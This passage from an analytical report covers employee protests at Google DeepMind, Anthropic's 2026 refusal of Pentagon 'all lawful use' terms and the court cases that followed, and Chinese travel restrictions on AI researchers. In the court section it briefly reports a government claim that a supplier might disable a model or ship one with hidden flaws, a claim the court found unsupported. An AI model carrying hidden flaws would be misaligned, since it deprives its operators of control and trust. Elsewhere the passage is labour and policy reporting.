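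In 2026 Google could tell its staff that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and by early May Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had too. But the Pentagon also had willing suppliers in 2018, and Google still gave up Maven. Competition is therefore a better explanation for why employees had so little leverage over the government in both years than for why Google changed its mind. It did make quitting less useful in 2026, because researchers who wanted to work for a large American AI company without such an agreement had few choices besides Anthropic.

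Government pressure had increased much more. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google also faced antitrust cases and had many other government contracts to lose. In 2018 it could give up Maven without fearing that the government would punish the rest of its business.

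This is probably the most important difference, but it can't explain everything. Google removed its limits on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, eleven months before the Pentagon set its deadline. Its leaders were apparently already willing to do more military work, and the pressure in 2026 gave them another reason.

Layoffs may have made employees more cautious. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers' leverage. This may be true of Google as a whole but explains less about DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Fear for their jobs also hasn't stopped Google employees from signing petitions. In July 2026, more than 4,500 signed one asking for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers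 demand layoff protections*.

That petition is also evidence that Google's control of internal communication was not the only reason the 2026 protest was smaller. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. But employees could still gather thousands of signatures when an issue affected them directly, and Turner collected 250 in a day or two.

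Secrecy seems to have mattered more. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune in early May that many colleagues still did not know about the agreement, although by then around a thousand people had signed the letter. The 2018 protesters knew about a contract that was already running and had time to organise before it came up for renewal. In 2026 employees had to prevent an agreement without knowing when it would be signed.

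The size of the military market is a weaker explanation. Military spending on AI has grown, and in 2026 the Pentagon requested more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. But in 2018 Google gave up the chance of a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Alphabet's revenue reached $109.9 billion in one quarter of 2026, and at that rate a contract bringing in $1 billion a year would be less than 0.25% of its revenue.

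Few Google employees are therefore likely to have kept quiet to protect the value of their shares. An employee with $1 million of Alphabet shares would lose about $2,300 if such a protest succeeded and the share price fell in proportion to the lost revenue. The loss could be much larger if the government retaliated, as it had against Anthropic. An employee at a smaller company that depended more on one contract would also have more to lose.

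Government pressure and the earlier change in management's attitude probably explain why Google did not give way. In 2018 it could satisfy its employees without losing much, but by 2026 it could not be sure how much it would lose by refusing the government. Secrecy and the loss of the old mailing lists help to explain why the protest was smaller, but it is unclear whether 3,000 signatures would have been enough in 2026.

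Few employees put pressure on Google by resigning over the agreement. When Turner published his account, he knew of only one other person who had done so, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android operating system. Mayrhofer feared that the military would use Google's AI for mass surveillance of Europeans like himself. In *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he says that he was privileged because he was a tenured academic and did not depend on his Google salary. He did not blame the members of his team who stayed. Like the West German physicists of 1957, he could oppose a military policy without giving up his livelihood.

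### The October resignations

In October 2026, two more DeepMind researchers resigned over military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient.

Liguori objected to the Pentagon agreement and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from denying their services to particular parts of the government. Even if Liguori had convinced Google's leaders, they could not have cut off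 the Israeli military without breaking the contract.

Before she left, she tried to change the company from within. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act, and she also joined the effort to form a union. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public in April 2026. In her resignation letter, she told her colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm.

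Liguori also disclosed that her contract contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. She had been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but thought being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies was a different kind of risk. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI company with such a restrictive clause. British law overrides contract terms that stop workers from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, but political criticism of a lawful military contract might not be covered.

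Google gave way within weeks, saying in early November that new recruits would no longer face such restrictions after leaving, though existing contracts would stay the same. An executive also told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the company was looking to amend existing contracts as well. An amendment would protect staff better than the executive's assurance, which left the clause in place.

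By Turner's theory, Liguori should have achieved little, because she was not among the few people Google would struggle to replace. She succeeded through publicity, on an issue where Google could concede without losing revenue. OpenAI had also retreated quickly in 2024 when Vox exposed its exit agreements. Neither Liguori's resignation nor the publicity changed Google's military contracts.

### The London union

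DeepMind employees in London have also tried to gain leverage by unionising. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that staff had voted to do so by early May. Two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, then asked Google to recognise them voluntarily, which would have meant agreeing to negotiate with them on the employees' behalf.

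On 20 May, Google refused to recognise the unions but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that handles such disputes, to impose recognition.

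The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had passed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees who wanted a union and to those who did not. Google had meanwhile agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

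On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the committee. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google would have to respect the result. The unions would win if more employees voted for recognition than against it.

Reports differ on how many employees the unions would represent, but the figure of 1,000 is better supported for now. WIRED, which had seen the application, reported roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn gives 1,200 but uses the same figure for the whole London office, so it may include people outside the group the unions want to represent. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) does not settle the number, because it concerns an earlier application by the same unions against Google UK and gives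 no staff count.

The organisers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse on ethical grounds to work on projects such as technology that would help governments carry out surveillance or kill civilians indiscriminately. Management argues that the union could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, which is close to what the law says. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a union that wins recognition through the committee can require an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Other subjects are included only if both sides agree. Winning the ballot would therefore not oblige Google to discuss its contract with the Pentagon.

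A union could still help employees to act together. In 2020, Belfield judged weak unions to be the main factor in employers' favour. A recognised union would have officials who could speak for DeepMind's staff, and it might also make a strike easier to organise. British law protects strikes only over employment matters, such as working conditions and the allocation of duties, so a strike over whether researchers must work on weapons would probably have a better chance of protection than one demanding that Google cancel a contract.

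Liguori thinks that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance, though she does not claim that one is near. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's human resources staff worry a lot about losing researchers. But the British union would not represent Google's Gemini researchers in California, who could take over at least some of the work. Organisers want to win recognition soon, before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable.

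On 1 December Steinhorn described the ballot as upcoming but gave no date. The organisers hoped more than half of the staff would vote.

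## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a Pentagon demand similar to the terms that Google accepted two months later despite its employees' opposition. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and defence contractors, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic kept its limits on how its AI could be used but did not change the Pentagon's policy.

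### Leaving OpenAI to start a rival

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left after disagreements over how the company was developing AI. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own with trusted people.

Hirschman's worry applies to OpenAI, which lost some of the people most likely to argue for caution. His unhappy customers could only choose between existing sellers, but Anthropic's founders created a new employer for researchers who shared their concerns. No weapons physicist could do that under a state monopoly. Edward Teller came closest when his lobbying helped create the Livermore laboratory, but the government paid for it and decided what to do with its bombs. Anthropic's founders could raise private money and set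 conditions for every customer, including the government.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

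Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which could take the personal data that the government can already buy and combine it into a full picture of anyone's life.

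His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but thought current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He said that he had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable, but that officials had not accepted the offer.

These limits were narrower than earlier ones. The West German physicists of 1957 refused any part in nuclear weapons, and Google's 2018 principles excluded all AI whose main purpose was to injure people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, agreed that no large language model was ready for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports both reactions.

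The limits were also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. Even if the Pentagon had agreed to both limits, Anthropic would have had to trust it to follow them.

### The February deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful use" terms. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails were respectful, but the dispute was becoming public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Newspapers quoted Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

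Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. He threatened that the Pentagon might otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and military suppliers from working with it. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

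Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. They made more sense as bargaining. The designation would make refusal expensive, and the Defense Production Act would make it pointless, because the government could take what the company was withholding. The government never tested whether the law reaches that far, but if it does, a private AI company is less different from a state weapons laboratory than it looks.

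Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier without disrupting military operations. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex". An Anthropic spokesperson said the Pentagon's last compromise included wording that would let it disregard the safeguards at will.

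President Donald Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3.47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he signed on 3 March. Michael emailed Amodei the next morning to say "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

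### What the designation does

Congress created the designation in 2010 because it feared adversaries would sabotage military computer systems through the companies that supplied them. The designation lets the defence secretary exclude a company from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. The Pentagon also excluded Claude under a second law, passed in 2018, so two courts heard the case. Amodei said the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

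Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. He said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded it had no legal basis for this part of the order.

The announcements frightened Anthropic's customers. More than 100 businesses contacted the company about them, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. But it estimated that the punishment, if fully enforced, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a loss of $2 billion would have been 20 times the agreement's maximum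 annual value.

The actual damage seems to have been smaller. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, and by May investors valued the company far more highly than a year earlier. The government argued in court that Anthropic's growing revenue showed it had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had intervened. The risk remains, however. After a ruling against Anthropic in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

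### The case against a supplier's veto

The government argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not a technology company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. A commander who relies on an AI model needs to know that its supplier will not object halfway through an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

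DW reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have made little practical difference. But officials may still object to a supplier forbidding things they never intend to do, particularly if other suppliers might then ask for limits of their own.

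Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, put the argument more moderately. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a company supplies something the military depends on but keeps control over some lawful uses.

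This is a good reason to choose another supplier, as Anthropic accepted, but a much weaker reason to label the company a potential saboteur. Amodei had offered to help with the transition and, before the designation, had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

The democratic objection is also stronger against a company than against an individual scientist. The physicists who advised West Germany in 1957 to give up atomic weapons withheld only their own work. Anthropic was willing to sell its product but wanted to restrict what an elected government did with it afterwards.

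### Support from rivals' employees

In the week of the deadline, employees at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total had passed 330 by the next morning and nearly 900 had signed by 10 March. The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

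The signers treated the dispute as a coordination problem. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. A company has less reason to refuse the terms if it expects its rivals to accept them, since it would lose the business without preventing the military use. The signers hoped that showing agreement among employees would make their leaders more likely to refuse together.

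The letter showed where employees stood, but that was not enough, because executives made the decision and the letter did not commit anyone to resign. The signers were also a tiny share of the staff at Google and OpenAI. Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people, though most did not work on AI, and the signers included senior research scientists. In 2023, by contrast, 96% of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. The letter also left out xAI, which had already accepted "all lawful use" terms and agreed to some classified work. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would still have had one willing supplier.

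A second coalition, of unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, published its own letter on 27 February. The coalition asked the companies to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose their work for immigration agencies.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed an amicus brief supporting the company. They included Google's Jeff Dean, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness and discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

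Judge Lin later cited the brief as evidence that the punishment would deter others from speaking. The brief probably did not change the result, because the government had not disputed that point. The employees also filed a brief with the appeals court, where Anthropic lost.

The brief is still evidence that some researchers were loyal to more than their employer. OpenAI and Google stood to gain if the Pentagon excluded a competitor, and many of the signers presumably owned shares in one of them. But the brief did not require either company to give up anything, which may explain why someone as senior as Dean signed it.

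### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 26 February that he would seek the same limits as Anthropic. The military could already use OpenAI's models for less sensitive work, and he was negotiating to extend their use to classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

OpenAI's agreement allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the wording it published relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and many OpenAI employees were unhappy too. Some customers cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart.

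On 2 March Altman said that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and that it had looked opportunistic. He announced additions to the contract:

| Subject | First published wording | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | Must comply with existing law | An explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including tracking people with commercially bought personal data |
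| Intelligence agencies | No separate exclusion | Agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further change to the contract |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

The new surveillance wording addressed Amodei's example of data that the government can lawfully buy, but it still covered only intentional surveillance. The weapons clause was weaker because the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its own policy.

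OpenAI's critics achieved more in three days than Google's employees did in two months of campaigning. No one can separate the staff's influence from that of customers, who could switch to Claude in minutes. The Pentagon could also accept the change easily, since its spokesman had just said it did not want to carry out mass surveillance. Losing Anthropic gave it another reason to keep OpenAI satisfied.

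The changes did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, and she announced her resignation on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI did not reopen the agreement after she left. Losing one senior employee was evidently much less of a problem for the company than the threat of losing nearly all its staff had been in 2023.

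### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had complained about the company's conduct in the press in his four-page memo justifying the designation.

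The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model after the Pentagon installed it, and the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that the only difference was whether officials trusted Anthropic, and that openly refusing contract terms was not evidence of planned sabotage. She also cited Michael's hopeful email of 4 March, which made little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur.

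On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI purchases during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The decision left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

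On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, both had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

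The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how far judges should defer to a defence secretary who says he does not trust a supplier. If every advanced AI model is unpredictable, unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. But officials might reasonably worry more about an unpredictable product when its maker has objected to some of its uses.

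| Government action | What it restricts | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement the same day | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
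| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain, including through contractors | The appeals court upheld it |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

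The request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory would give Anthropic little control over how the military uses AI. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The courts can make refusal less dangerous by protecting a company from some kinds of punishment, but they cannot make the government accept the company's terms.

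### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, according to the department's chief technology officer (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to finish within weeks.

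Replacing Claude took slightly longer than the six months Trump had allowed, so it was possible but not easy. Legal uncertainty may have caused some of the delay. The government managed DuPont's departure from Hanford in 1946 more easily because it owned the reactors. Anthropic owned its models, but several competitors were willing to sell close substitutes.

Amodei also gave up some bargaining power by promising that Claude would remain available on Anthropic's terms for as long as the Pentagon needed it, which meant the Pentagon could change suppliers in an orderly way. A sudden withdrawal during military operations would have hurt the Pentagon far more. But the promise was probably sensible, because withdrawing suddenly might also have endangered soldiers, turned the public against Anthropic and persuaded the government to use the Defense Production Act.

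Anthropic's position was stronger when it had something its competitors could not match. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it, although the government was still defending the designation in court. Anthropic offered the model to help secure important software, and there is no public evidence that it demanded a change in the Pentagon's terms in return, so it is unclear how much the government would have conceded for access. Any advantage would have been temporary, because rivals tend to catch up.

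### Researchers, executives and loyalty

Amodei and Anthropic's other leaders made the decision to refuse. Lin's account of the negotiations describes Amodei's exchanges with Michael and Hegseth and mentions no threat by employees to resign if he gave in. Anthropic's researchers may have agreed with him, but that would not show that they could have made him refuse.

The line between researchers and executives is less clear at Anthropic than at Google, however. Anthropic's founders had been researchers at OpenAI, and they still control the company's general shareholder vote. They gained the power to refuse by becoming the employer. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who argued that the atomic scientists failed because other people made the decisions, might think this is the right lesson to draw from that failure. But Anthropic's founders could decide only what their own company sold.

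A company also has more to withhold than any one researcher. The Pentagon lost nothing when Kalinowski resigned, because OpenAI kept its models and the rest of its staff. Anthropic's refusal, however, forced the Pentagon to replace a system that it used for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Any influence researchers had on the government came through the firm.

Staff loyalty could have made Anthropic's refusal harder to break. A government has good reason to wait if it expects a company's employees to panic over their shares or leave for a rival with military contracts, but less reason if most of them would accept a financial loss to keep the company's limits. Loyalty to a mission also restricts executives, because employees who joined for the mission might leave if the company abandoned it. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for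 which our company was founded".

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Before the dispute, Anthropic had retained a larger share of its staff than its competitors had, but loyalty may not have been the reason. The company's valuation also kept growing in 2026, so employees who supported the refusal did not end up having to sacrifice their savings for it.

Appeals to employees' loyalty also carried risks. On 27 February Amodei sent his employees a memo saying the government disliked Anthropic partly because it had held to its limits "with integrity". He also accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of telling "straight up lies" about their agreement. The memo leaked within a week, and the government used it in court as evidence of the company's hostility. Lin noted that there was no evidence officials had known about the memo when they made the designation.

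Loyalty may also have discouraged employees from objecting to the military work that Anthropic did accept, such as offensive cyber operations. Those who disliked that work could tell themselves that their company was already taking a greater risk than its rivals, and an internal protest during the dispute might have looked like helping the Pentagon. The researchers' own leverage would have been clearer if Amodei had accepted the Pentagon's terms and they had tried to reverse his decision.

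## AI researchers at private companies in China

AI researchers in China can choose between competing private employers, much as American researchers can. Alibaba and the start-up DeepSeek train advanced models, and most of the country's leading AI engineers became known for their work at large technology companies or start-ups. The American government put pressure on Anthropic as a company, but the Chinese government has also restricted individuals. It has reportedly required some researchers to get permission before they travel abroad, and in 2026 it made Meta give up a start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore.

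### Reported limits on travel

*China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina 2025) summarises a February 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Officials feared that experts would give away secrets, and that the United States might have executives detained and use them in negotiations, as they thought it had done with a Huawei executive in Canada. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month, and another founder had cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions.

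By May 2026, advice about foreign travel had become a requirement for some people. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, but not usually on employees of private companies.

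The evidence about DeepSeek is thinner. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* states that the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in 2026 and that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. It cites the Bloomberg report, which mentions confiscated passports only at state-owned companies. The Next Web may have had another source, but the approval requirement is better supported than the claim about passports.

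In September the restrictions reached the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who needed approval even for short trips, according to a second Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). The rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted person's relatives. It would make defection less likely, since a researcher on an approved trip abroad has a strong reason to return if their family is still in China.

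All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the May report. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The accounts are probably right about the general pattern, because two news organisations with their own sources described similar controls. It remains unknown how many researchers need approval and how often officials refuse it.

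### Exit bans and export controls

The government has published one relevant rule. Under Article 4 of the State Council's exit and entry regulation, officials may stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break rules on export control or the import and export of technology in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The state news agency Xinhua's English announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), deals mostly with safety warnings for travellers and mentions only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

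The same article limits exit bans for two other kinds of offence to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for technology offences. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They need not do so if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation, in which case a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport.

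The regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. The week before, China's internet regulator told the public that the regulation was aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

This regulation does not explain the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported. 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读* that it creates no general requirement to get permission to leave. Article 4 penalises people who have broken a rule, whereas the reported approvals apply to people officials consider important, whether or not they have done anything wrong. If the reports are accurate, officials are relying on some other authority, which they have not publicly identified.

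Export rules could also make taking knowledge abroad riskier. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through research papers or open-source releases. A researcher could presumably still use published methods at a foreign company, but passing on an unpublished method might count as an export, depending on the final wording of the rules. Breaching the controls could lead to an exit ban under Article 4. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

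### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Butterfly Effect, the company behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post story. Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

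Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation. The Financial Times reported that they had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese centre for trade security, cites reports in March that the chief executive could not leave. The bans came before the new exit regulation, which CISTEC thinks gives such measures a clear legal basis.

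In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed the order. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. The founders regained control, but it was unclear who would own the company (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026). One possibility was that the Chinese technology company Tencent would become its largest shareholder.

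Moving a company to Singapore was therefore not enough to put it beyond the Chinese government's reach. The founders' presence in China probably helped the government, since an exit ban has no effect on someone who is already abroad. It is less clear how much the bans contributed to Meta's decision to comply, because Meta had its own reasons to avoid a long dispute with Beijing.

The case also affects researchers who own shares in start-ups, because those shares are worth more if foreign companies can bid for the business. The government showed that it could cancel such a sale after the buyer had completed it, so employees of other Chinese start-ups now have reason to expect fewer foreign buyers. Their wealth depends partly on staying on good terms with the government, even though they do not work for it.

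| Measure | Who it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States, 2025 | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed sources |
| Approval before foreign travel, May 2026 | Some founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Unnamed sources |
| Approval for relatives' travel, September 2026 | Families of some AI and semiconductor executives | Unnamed sources |
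| Exit bans during the Manus investigation | Two co-founders | Press reports |
| Order to undo Meta's purchase, April 2026 | Meta and Manus | Government order, with which both companies complied |
| Exit bans for breaches of technology-export rules, September 2026 | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |

### The exits that remain

The reported restrictions do not stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies. A rival's offer can still help a researcher get higher pay or a better project, and an employer who fears losing the researcher has reason to listen to complaints.

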